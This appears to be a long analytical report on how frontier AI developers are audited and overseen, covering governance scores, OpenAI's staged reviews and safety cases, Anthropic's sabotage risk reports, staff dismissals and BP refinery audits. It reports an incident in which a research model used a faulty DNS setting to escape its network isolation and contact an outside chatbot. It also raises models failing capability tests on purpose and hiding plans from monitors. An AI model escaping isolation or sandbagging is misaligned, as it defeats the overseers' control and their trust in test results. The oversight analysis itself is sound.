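The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published governance scores for five developers in July 2025. The scores appear to come from SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means a company's framework doesn't mention a practice and 100% means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

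| July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function involved in AI governance | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Committee advising management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| People who can advise and challenge management | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
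| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk governance overall | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |

Google DeepMind scored 90% for its advisory committees but nothing for board oversight or for having people who can challenge management. Meta had fairly clear protocols for deciding on a release, but no board committee that the raters could credit. xAI scored 75% for naming people who are responsible for particular risks, but it had almost no higher-level oversight of their work.

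Microsoft isn't in the table, but it includes internal audit in its framework. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues still gave seven of twelve companies 0% for internal audit.

These ratings are based on documents, so a developer might have auditors working on AI safety without saying so publicly. But developers have had time to respond to the criticism. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audit.

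### OpenAI's staged reviews

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to change how it reviews models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

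During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can prevent harm on its own yet. Once employees start using a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation then provides less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. The table lists the main protections at each stage, with examples of what different reviewers could check.

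| Stage | Main protections | A question for a safety specialist | A question for an ordinary auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Would the monitors notice a model that hides its plans? | Is the network really closed, and who receives the alarm? |
| Use by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Do the alignment tests predict how the model behaves in real work? | Did the model pass the tests before employees got access? |
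| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | Will the classifiers hold up against new attacks? | Did outside testers examine the version that customers use? |

The case for specialists gets stronger as a model approaches release, because few people can judge whether a model will behave well outside a closed network. Many security auditors can test whether the network is closed.

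The reviews before employees get access also address one of the Future of Life Institute's criticisms. In July, the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before rather than after a model spreads through the company. OpenAI now first tests the model's alignment and how easily the company's monitors could detect unsafe behaviour.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that the specialists' systems can detect a problem quickly. A research model working on a search task found a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the task after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks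 in two independent layers.

No annual audit would have caught the model within 15 minutes. But the longest delay came after a person had started looking, and an auditor can ask what happened in that time without understanding machine learning. OpenAI has a system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would help if staff had trouble stopping the task, but would make little difference if they spent two hours deciding whether to stop it.

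### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI also argues that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through trial and error, developers should have structured documentation of why they believe it is safe. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

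Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases for frontier models typically use. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that other controls would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to try. Each argument relies on different evidence. To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer might cite its failed attempts at hacking tasks, but those would be poor evidence if the model had failed on purpose. Specialists are the people most likely to notice this weakness in the evidence.

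A developer's safety specialists usually also write the safety case under review. A researcher who has spent three months building the argument that a model is unlikely to sabotage its training will probably read the evidence more generously than someone who didn't work on it. A company can reduce this problem by giving the finished case to specialists who didn't write it, as Anthropic has done.

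A written safety case also gives ordinary auditors specific claims to test. If one of the claims is that a training cluster has no route to the internet, auditors can look for one. In September, OpenAI's research model found such a route.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic assessed whether misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, such as sabotaging people's work, could contribute to a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR (2025) notes that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1 and future models within a specified scope. Anthropic asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR to review the report, as a trial of one possible way to hold itself to account.

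METR saw the unredacted report and other internal material, including a draft of the stress testers' review. It also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. The stress testers already worked inside the company, so they needed fewer special arrangements. For the next report, in February 2026, Anthropic said that its technical employees, including the stress testers, could read the passages it had withheld from the public.

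Neither reviewer rejected the conclusion, though both had concerns about the report. According to Anthropic, the team that wrote it largely agreed with the two reviews and saw many ways to improve the report and the safeguards. The team didn't accept every concern, and it published the report with some disagreements unresolved. METR regarded the exercise as a clear step towards rigorous outside scrutiny. But it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

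This is probably the best public evidence that in-house specialists can do the job. Anthropic let its own staff criticise a report on one of its main products and then published the criticism. However, a harsh review would have embarrassed the company without putting a release at risk. Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability threshold that would have made such a report necessary, so the report was, in Anthropic's words, "not currently load-bearing" under its scaling policy.

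The two reviews were also not fully independent, because METR had read the internal stress testers' draft. This let METR check whether the stress testers had raised the right problems. But it may also have focused METR's attention on those problems, making it more likely that both reviews would overlook the same one.

The stakes were higher for the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic prepared in February 2026 to comply with its scaling policy. METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out, read the stress testers' draft again and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also judged the redactions against four criteria, which gave readers some protection against a company hiding an embarrassing passage by calling it sensitive. Anthropic revised the report during this process, and METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March and published an appendix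 on how its two reviews differed.

METR's public reviews came too late to inform the decision to launch the model, though they could still improve the safeguards. Anthropic had planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, and METR published its reviews on 12 March, when customers had been using the model for weeks.

After reviewing one company's argument, METR assessed the risks from several developers' internal use of AI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the publication. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of this kind. Its disagreement with Anthropic in May over the risks of automated research, described earlier, is another reason not to treat agreement among a company's own specialists as conclusive.

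### What specialists are badly placed to check

In the Three Lines Model, safety specialists belong to the second line, inside management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has several jobs that make it hard for the group to be independent. It oversees the Preparedness Framework, recommends safeguards under it and can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. It also decides whether to tell the public about a safety incident when staff disagree. If the group had approved a safeguard that later failed, it might have to decide whether to tell the public about its own mistake.

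The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. This would help when the specialists are right and executives are in a hurry. It would not correct the specialists' own mistakes, and it would make the group the decision-maker as well as the adviser. The board would then have even more reason to seek a separate account of how the group reached its decisions.

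Anthropic's stress testers are more independent of the work they review, since their job is to find fault with it, but they are still colleagues of the people they criticise. Management can also dismiss safety staff, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026.

A more basic problem is that specialists mostly ask whether a safety argument is correct. They seldom check whether the company followed its own process, which is often duller work and wouldn't make much of a research paper. The sabotage reports leave an auditor with several questions of this kind:

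- Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finalised it on 26 October. Did anyone check whether the conclusion still held after those 67 days?
- The authors listed some possible improvements in an appendix. Who was responsible for each one, and has anyone confirmed that it happened?
- Did the people who approved the launch of Opus 4.6 have the stress testers' review in front of them?
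- Did anyone ask the stress testers to soften their draft?

Anthropic may have good answers to all of these questions. But somebody has to ask them, and the answers are in emails, meeting records and dated drafts, which auditors usually have more experience examining than safety researchers do.

### The auditor who adds only paperwork

Safety researchers have a serious reply to this, which is that an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures and still miss a bad test. Suppose an auditor examines the file for a recent release at OpenAI. Both reports are there, the dates are in order, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the board committee heard about it, so the auditor reports no problems. But the test for biological weapons risks was far too easy, and any competent specialist would have seen this in the first ten pages. The audit has taken several days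 of the researchers' time and made the directors more confident in a bad test.

The case for relying on the developer's own safety specialists is right about audits of the model itself. Schuett reviews a study of IT auditing in which the auditors' technical competence was one of the factors that contributed to audit quality. Auditors who can't follow a capability test shouldn't give an opinion on it. They should tell the board that nobody independent has checked it, which is more useful than a clean report.

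The case for relying on the developer's own safety specialists is weaker as an argument against internal audit in general, because auditors can find many problems without that expertise. Ordinary audit skills are enough for much of the work of reviewing access controls, incident response and governance.

To audit the model itself, the auditors could borrow specialists. A safety researcher could join the audit team for a year and review models that she had no part in building. She would answer to the chief audit executive during that year, and her old manager shouldn't decide her pay or her next job. This would be hard on a small safety team, which might lose one of its best people when it needs her most. A developer could start with a less disruptive arrangement, leaving its stress testers where they are and having auditors check once a year what the testers saw, who answered their objections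 and whether the company made the fixes it promised.

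## Whether employees can judge their employer

The three views of how to check a frontier developer differ first on independence. Supporters of internal audit believe that an employee can judge the company honestly if the board protects her job. Supporters of outside verification doubt that any protection is strong enough while the company pays her. People who would rely on the developer's safety specialists worry less about independence, because an independent opinion is of little use if the person giving it can't understand the test.

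### What each safeguard prevents

Board control over hiring and firing stops an executive from choosing a compliant head of audit or getting rid of a critical one. But a chief executive can still keep the head of audit out of meetings and turn down her requests for staff until she resigns, and the board doesn't vote on a resignation. Directors should therefore interview any departing head of audit in private. Board control also doesn't protect the auditors who work for her, because they are employed on the same terms as other staff.

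Giving the board control over the head of audit's pay prevents managers from using pay as a less visible form of punishment. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* analyses a 2015 global survey of internal auditors. Of the 2,387 respondents who said who ultimately evaluates the head of audit, 49% named the board or one of its committees, and 49% named the chief executive or another manager. About half of these heads of audit were therefore rated by somebody whose work they might have to criticise. The standards call only for the board to give input on pay and performance, so a developer that wants more independence would have to let a board committee set the pay and evaluate the performance.

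Private sessions with directors let auditors speak to the board without executives hearing and answering everything they say. These sessions work best on a fixed schedule. A head of audit who has to request a private meeting alerts the chief executive that something is wrong, so she may delay the request until she is certain.

Cooling-off periods keep people from auditing their own work. The professional standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This matters a lot at a frontier developer because the people best able to audit a safety classifier are often the ones who built it. At one major release every 110 days, a researcher who joined the audit team would be unable to audit her own classifier for about three releases. She could audit other people's work in the meantime, though in a small company she may have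 had a part in most of it.

The same problem arises when auditors move to other jobs in the company. Some companies use internal audit to train future managers, which attracts capable people who want to learn the business. But an auditor who hopes to join the research division next year has a reason to be lenient with its head. A developer could bar auditors from moving to a team they have audited within the past year, and could treat chief audit executive as the holder's last job at the company.

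Outside quality reviews are meant to catch a slow decline that nobody inside notices, such as tests that become more superficial each year. The professional standards require one at least every five years. A frontier developer might release 16 models in that time, so it would need reviews more often. The reviewers should compare draft audit reports with the final versions to check whether any serious findings were made to sound milder.

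### How often executives put pressure on auditors

Schuett calls staying independent of senior management an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function and cites five studies from 2010 to 2023, including one by Roussy (2013).

Two surveys give an idea of the scale. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed heads of audit in North America, interviewed others around the world and ran focus groups, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). The Journal of Accountancy puts the survey sample at 494. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

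- 54.7% said that somebody had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding.
- 49.0% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an instruction to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

An audit team controlled by executives can do more harm than having no audit team, because executives can use it against their critics. At an AI company, they might have auditors search the access records of a safety researcher who keeps raising objections.

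The global survey produced lower numbers. Rittenberg reports that 23% of 10,055 internal auditors had at some point been told to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding or report, while 65% had not and 11% preferred not to answer. Among heads of audit, the share was 29%. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

Neither survey shows how often the auditors gave in. Both count instructions over a whole career, so even the higher figure needn't mean constant pressure. If every respondent had been a head of audit for ten years, 54.7% would mean a chance of about 7.6% a year. Some of the instructions probably came from honest disagreement about the facts, as Rittenberg points out. But auditors who lost their jobs and left the profession were unlikely to fill in the questionnaire.

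Among heads of audit who had felt pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 25% operations managers, 24% the chief financial officer, 12% the board and 6% the audit committee. Respondents could name more than one source. Every safeguard described above works by giving power to the board, so none helps much when the pressure comes from directors.

Among junior auditors who had felt pressure, 44% said it came from their own department. Their managers may have removed weak findings, which is part of a manager's job. The managers may also have softened good findings before any executive asked them to. An outside quality reviewer could tell the difference by reading the drafts and the evidence, but a director who sees only the final report could not.

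Rittenberg also reports what happened to auditors who resisted pressure. The most common consequence was exclusion from meetings (33%), then lost opportunities (18%). Budget cuts (4%), demotions (1%) and pay cuts (1%) were much less common. Formal safeguards may explain why the harshest punishments are rare. But a board that protects only the audit chief's job and salary doesn't prevent exclusion from meetings, and an auditor who no longer hears about release meetings can't find out whether anyone objected in them.

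A developer setting up its first audit team would start in a weak position, because auditors in small teams report pressure more often. In teams of up to nine people, 27% reported it, compared with 16% in teams of 300 to 999, though more people in the larger teams declined to answer, so the true gap may be smaller. In a follow-up question with 278 answers, at least 70% of respondents said the disputed finding would have reflected badly on key operational managers. Most serious findings about catastrophic risk at a frontier developer would also reflect badly on such managers.

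### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced teams

A company can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep its own head of audit and bring in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Medium risk: the reporting line can be strong, but outsiders may not believe it | Low risk: the board's authority stays in place, and known experts take part in the important audits | Low risk, unless the firm has commercial conflicts |
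| Expertise | Medium risk: staff know the technology but may have to learn auditing | Low risk: inside knowledge combined with outside skills | Medium risk: experienced auditors who don't know the company's systems |
| Information security | Low risk: secrets stay on the company's own systems | Medium risk: the company must control what specialists see | High risk: the company shares a lot, or the audits become shallow |
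| Cost and flexibility | Medium risk: slow to set up, with high fixed costs | Low risk: specialists come only when needed | Medium risk: quick to set up, but expensive to retender and oversee |

They favour an internal chief with outside specialists mainly because this arrangement is the most flexible. To audit the tests for biological weapons risks, for example, the chief can hire a virologist for six weeks instead of permanently. If next year's biggest risk is theft of the model weights, she can spend the same money on people who break into networks. Between these audits, the permanent team keeps track of what management promised to fix.

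The ratings for expertise and security seem right, but the independence rating is less convincing because it partly measures how independent the team looks. A well-known specialist makes an audit more credible to outsiders, but the audit chief still decides what the specialist examines and what goes into the report. If executives have captured the chief, the specialist's name could make a weak audit more persuasive. The contract should therefore let specialists take disagreements straight to the board committee. Hiring them would then add some real independence, since their careers don't depend on the developer's executives.

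If a company outsources its whole internal audit function, the auditors no longer depend on the company for promotion, but their firm still depends on it to renew the contract. A firm that also sells consulting to the company has a further reason to soften its criticism. Gomez and colleagues also doubt that a frontier developer could practicably give an outside firm the broad access it would need.

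### Shares, founders and a small world

Independence is harder for internal auditors at AI companies than at banks, partly because many AI company employees hold shares in their employer. An auditor who holds shares would lose money if her findings lowered their value.

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor holds shares worth $3 million, and one of her findings would delay a release and lower the share price by 5%, costing her $150,000. Suppose the delay would also remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless. Removing that risk is worth only $3,000 to her as a shareholder, even if the disaster would cost other people billions. Her shares give her an interest in the company's survival, but a much smaller one than society has in avoiding the disaster.

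The obvious remedy is to pay auditors in cash and have them sell any shares they own. Selling is easier at a listed company than at a private one, where employees can often sell only at set times. Unvested shares cause a separate problem, because an employee usually forfeits them if she loses her job. The more of her wealth is unvested, the more money she risks by resisting an instruction.

Gomez and colleagues mention founder-led companies as places where independence is hard to preserve. The board can protect an auditor from the chief executive only if it can stand up to him. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would have to protect the head of audit. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and used it, but couldn't make the decision last. Anthropic has tried to limit this problem with its Long-Term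 Benefit Trust, which could elect and remove some of the company's directors when Schuett was writing. A head of audit there might be able to turn to directors who don't owe their seats to the founders or investors.

An auditor who wants to keep working in AI safety also has few possible employers, and people at those companies often know each other. Rules that protect her from dismissal at one company won't help her much if she expects to get a bad reputation at the others.

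### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a company has punished its critics. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

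OpenAI said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations, but didn't disclose what they were. It also didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

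The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
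- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

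Much of the dispute is about facts that someone with access could check. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the rules were still changing. Dated versions of the policies would show who is right. Wang's request to IT and her message to the executive should have left records, and Korbak's messages to METR also exist.

The motive is harder to establish, because both sides could be partly right. An employee may break a real rule, and the company may enforce it only because he has become a nuisance. An investigator would have to compare his treatment with that of other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI's account would look much weaker if colleagues who mishandled similar information for commercial reasons got a warning, and stronger if they also lost their jobs.

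### Protected routes to directors and outsiders

OpenAI employees already had ways to raise concerns. In June 2024, the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Balesni says he was also in contact with directors. If his account is right, that contact did not protect him when management decided to dismiss him.

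In an earlier complaint of this kind, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. Zvi relays this account in *OpenAI #8*, but it rests on Aschenbrenner's word alone. If it is accurate, OpenAI disciplined an employee for warning the board about security.

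Korbak and Balesni's work required them to talk to outsiders under their own names, so an anonymous hotline would not have solved their problem. They needed written rules on what they could share, with whom, and who could approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for such rules in their letter. The request seems reasonable whichever side is right, because clear rules would protect honest employees and make real violations easier to prove.

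The rules should also cover what happens before a dismissal. A company could require a board committee to review any plan to dismiss anyone who had raised a safety concern or worked with outside investigators in the past year. Internal auditors could gather the records for the committee. If they confirmed that the employee had broken a rule that the company enforces consistently, the dismissal could go ahead. The committee could also tell remaining staff that it had examined the case, without publishing private details. At OpenAI, employees had to choose between a brief company statement and a letter from the people it had fired.

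Employees could also take their concerns to the internal auditors first, as Schuett proposes. For an employee torn between her values and her loyalty to colleagues, talking to an internal auditor is a smaller step than talking to a journalist or a regulator. The auditor could also tell her what other steps she could take and what protection, if any, the law provides.

Reporting a concern to internal audit presents two difficulties. First, an auditor can't promise complete secrecy, because she may have to investigate and tell the board. If only four people knew about a test result, the head of research will probably guess who reported it. Second, the complaint may be about something the auditors approved. An engineer who thinks the monitoring is broken would be asking the team that recently called it satisfactory to admit a mistake. Employees therefore need another route, such as a direct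 line to the chair of the board committee, and they should know about it before they need it.

None of the three dismissed researchers was an internal auditor. They worked under management, and OpenAI could dismiss them without the board approval that the professional standards require for dismissing a head of audit. The case therefore doesn't show whether internal audit's safeguards work. It does suggest what staff auditors might face, because they would have no more formal protection than the researchers had unless the company extended the rule on dismissal to the whole team.

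### What would settle the question

Developers could answer much of this with documents that contain no technical secrets. The easiest to publish is the audit charter, which would show whether the auditors may examine dangerous-capability tests, who sets the chief auditor's pay, and whether she may speak to outside evaluators without permission. But a charter shows only how the company designed the safeguards, and an audit team controlled by management could still have an excellent charter.

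Records of why heads of audit left would be more informative. When a listed US company changes its external auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements between them, and the departing firm must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A developer could voluntarily do the same when its head of audit leaves. If five developers each had a head of audit who stayed four years on average, there would be only about a dozen departures in a decade, so outsiders would learn more from reading each account than from counting departures.

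The best evidence that internal auditors can judge their employer would be findings that the board acted on against management's wishes. Each year, a board could publish how many serious findings management disputed, how many of those the board upheld, and whether management then fixed the problems. A company with no disputes for several years might have cooperative executives, or auditors who have learned to leave out findings that management would dispute. An outside reviewer could find out which by comparing draft reports with the final versions. The clearest case would be one in which an audit finding led the board to delay a release that the chief executive wanted, and the head of audit kept her job, her budget and her place in meetings over the following year.

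## Whether internal audit finds the failures that matter

Independent auditors are useful only if they find the problems that could cause a catastrophe, and sceptics doubt that they do. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to become "rituals of verification". Auditors often can't judge the quality of the work, so they check the control systems and paperwork around it. Organisations respond by producing the records auditors want to see, so an audit can make everybody feel safer without changing the work.

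Suppose a frontier developer's auditors ask for proof that a senior researcher reviews every dangerous-capability test. The company introduces a review form, and a year later every test has a signed one. If the researchers only glance at each form for two minutes before signing it, the company's audit results have improved without any improvement in its tests.

Other critics think the Three Lines Model blurs responsibility. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), writing about banks, argued that the people taking risks had poor incentives, that the second line often lacked independence and skill, and that internal auditors could misjudge the risks. They proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. Leech and Hanlon (2016) wanted the model to give the chief executive and the board explicit roles. Extra lines can also weaken oversight if people in each line take less care because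 they expect others to catch their mistakes.

Schuett notes these criticisms but keeps the model, citing a judgment that it is the most carefully articulated risk management system so far. That judgment is a good reason to use the model to explain who does what, but it isn't evidence that the model prevents accidents.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have studied internal audit for decades, and most of the results are favourable. The studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Perceived risk is the weakest of these measures, because an audit done only for show could lower it too.

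Lin and colleagues (2011) studied 214 US companies that had to report on their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They counted "material weaknesses", flaws in those controls serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. Companies with better-educated internal auditors disclosed fewer of them, as did companies whose auditors followed up earlier problems. But companies whose internal and external auditors coordinated closely disclosed more, perhaps because coordination helped them find weaknesses that other companies missed.

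Ege (2015) used confidential data to score the quality of companies' internal audit functions. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have a known case of misconduct by management, such as accounting fraud. This held after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

Information security is closer to the problems a frontier developer faces. Steinbart and colleagues (2012) used interviews to study how internal auditors and security staff work together, and Schuett cites the study as evidence that internal IT audits can improve security. In a later study, the same researchers found that organisations where the two teams had a better relationship reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents.

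These studies can't show how much internal audit reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Careful managers tend to hire good auditors and also run the rest of the company well, so the auditors may get credit for the managers' work. Cause and effect can also be reversed, because an executive committing fraud has a reason to keep the audit team weak.

Counting reported weaknesses is also misleading. Suppose one company has 20 weaknesses and its auditors find 20% of them, while another has 10 and its auditors find 60%. The first company reports four weaknesses and the second reports six, so the safer company with the better auditors looks worse.

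Most of the outcomes in this research are financial. Accounting errors are common and accountants largely agree on what counts as one, so researchers can compare hundreds of companies. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. For example, if five of ten AI developers had good internal audit, and it cut each one's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance that none of the ten had a catastrophe in five years would be 0.99^25 × 0.98^25, or about 47%. With no catastrophes to compare, researchers would learn almost nothing about whether internal audit had reduced the risk.

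Official inquiries into disasters can show what auditors looked at, what they reported and who read it in much more detail. They have the opposite bias, toward failures, because disasters that an audit prevented don't lead to inquiries. They are therefore better evidence of how internal audit fails than of how often.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The main gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. Most of the people killed or injured didn't need to be in the area during the start-up.

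BP's own staff had audited the refinery's controls against catastrophe for years before the explosion, and those audits are probably the closest well-documented parallel to an audit of a frontier developer's controls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports the findings of the official accident investigation. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined safety management at all five of BP's US refineries. The panel interviewed more than 700 people, but its job was to recommend improvements rather than find the cause of the accident.

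Both inquiries focused on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP's managers had paid more attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents. They took a declining injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe.

US law required BP to audit each refinery's process safety every three years, and BP employees from other sites did these audits. They worked for the refining business, so they weren't an internal audit function in the professional sense. Other teams audited health, safety and environmental management more broadly. BP's internal audit function, in London, reviewed the findings of those broader audits across the group.

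#### What the auditors covered and missed

A process safety audit typically lasted one working week, so at a site as large as Texas City the auditors couldn't check every safety requirement in every unit. Auditors had to have at least ten years' experience, but they didn't have to be trained in auditing. The Baker Panel also thought the audits were limited because almost all the auditors were BP employees, who knew mainly how BP did things.

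The findings of the panel's own technical consultants provide a rough test of the auditors' work. At two refineries, the consultants found several problems that the auditors had missed during an earlier BP audit. At three refineries, they thought the auditors had recorded some probable breaches of the law or company policy merely as suggestions for improvement.

Audit teams spent 60–70% of their time checking compliance in the field, but BP's own investigators concluded that audits at Texas City had focused on documented systems rather than on what people did. Power's criticism seems to fit here, because an auditor can spend most of the week on site and still mainly be confirming that a procedure exists.

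The auditors also missed the specific danger behind the explosion. In 2001, they examined hazard studies for the unit that later exploded, but none of their findings mentioned this danger. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the studies had not identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid into the vent system. The 1998 study had also left out two 1994 incidents in that system. The 2001 auditors did notice that many recommendations from the refinery's hazard studies were late. Auditors can find late recommendations by checking dates, but they need to understand the equipment to notice what a study has left out.

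#### What the auditors found

Despite these limits, BP's auditors had already identified many of the weaknesses that led to the accident. The table shows some of what they reported at Texas City.

| Audit | Findings |
|---|---|
| January 1998, under the previous owner | 44% of actions from hazard studies were behind schedule, and six of eight studies were overdue for renewal |
| March 2001 | Some recommendations from 1993 were still open; many critical alarms and emergency shutdown systems were overdue for inspection |
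| September 2003, a broader safety audit | The site was in poor condition, its budgets were too small for the known risks, and managers let safety actions stay overdue |
| 2004 | Critical instruments and relief valves were overdue for testing; 20% of open process safety actions were late |

The faulty gauge and alarm were part of the maintenance problem that auditors kept reporting. Managers also knew before the start-up that the gauge, a backup sight glass and a pressure valve weren't working properly, but nobody repaired them.

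This is evidence that audits can find serious problems. The auditors reported the kind of neglect that made the explosion possible, although they didn't predict the explosion itself. The refinery would have been much safer if it had acted on their findings.

#### What happened to the findings

The report from each process safety audit went to the refinery manager and a few local safety staff. The manager was largely free to decide how to respond. Executives apparently saw little of the detail, and the vice-president for safety and technology in refining didn't receive the reports.

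Information also became vaguer as it moved up the company, because managers at each level combined the refineries' results. In their 2004 report to the group chief executive, managers of the refining and marketing division described "real advancements" in safety but left out three major incidents at Texas City that year, in which three people died.

Refineries decided for themselves when to mark an audit finding as closed. Staff at the Cherry Point refinery closed a finding about untested fire-water systems before testing them. The next auditors wrote that this showed "intent of compliance—not actual compliance" and reported the same problem again. Staff at Texas City completed 95% of process safety actions on time in 2002 but 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since the company stopped counting it towards bonuses.

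In March 2004, a year before the Texas City refinery explosion, BP's internal auditors reported on 35 audits from across the group. They found that the most common problem was weak leadership and accountability, which appeared in 28 business units. They also found that business units didn't understand or address major hazards, and that leaders paid too little attention to finishing safety actions. A board would want this kind of report from its internal auditors.

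The auditors' report warned about major hazards and leadership. It reached the chief executive of refining and marketing, who told units to review vehicle safety and how they controlled hazardous work. Managers at Texas City responded with a programme focused on individual behaviour, which aimed to make workers follow the rules and punish those who deliberately broke them. In July, they reported the site's "best ever" injury rate.

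An auditor who checked only whether management had responded could have marked the finding as closed. To notice the problem, the auditor would have needed to check whether the response made an explosion less likely.

Money was another obstacle. The 2003 auditors had warned that budgets were too small for the known risks. In late 2004, refining executives asked for a further 25% cut, and the head of the refinery managed to restore less than half of it. The site had just made more than $1 billion in profit. The site's 2005 safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

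Five months after the explosion, BP's own internal auditors reported on the group's 2004 safety audits and described a problem Power would have recognised. They found "little consequence for failure to close actions", and wrote that some staff regarded the audits as a box-ticking exercise.

It is less clear how far up the company the warnings went. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that the audits and other warnings about process safety either never reached BP's executives and board or brought no response from them (Claims Journal, 2007). The Baker Panel reached much the same conclusion about the executives. The difference matters in practice because a better reporting line helps only if the people who receive the warnings would act on them.

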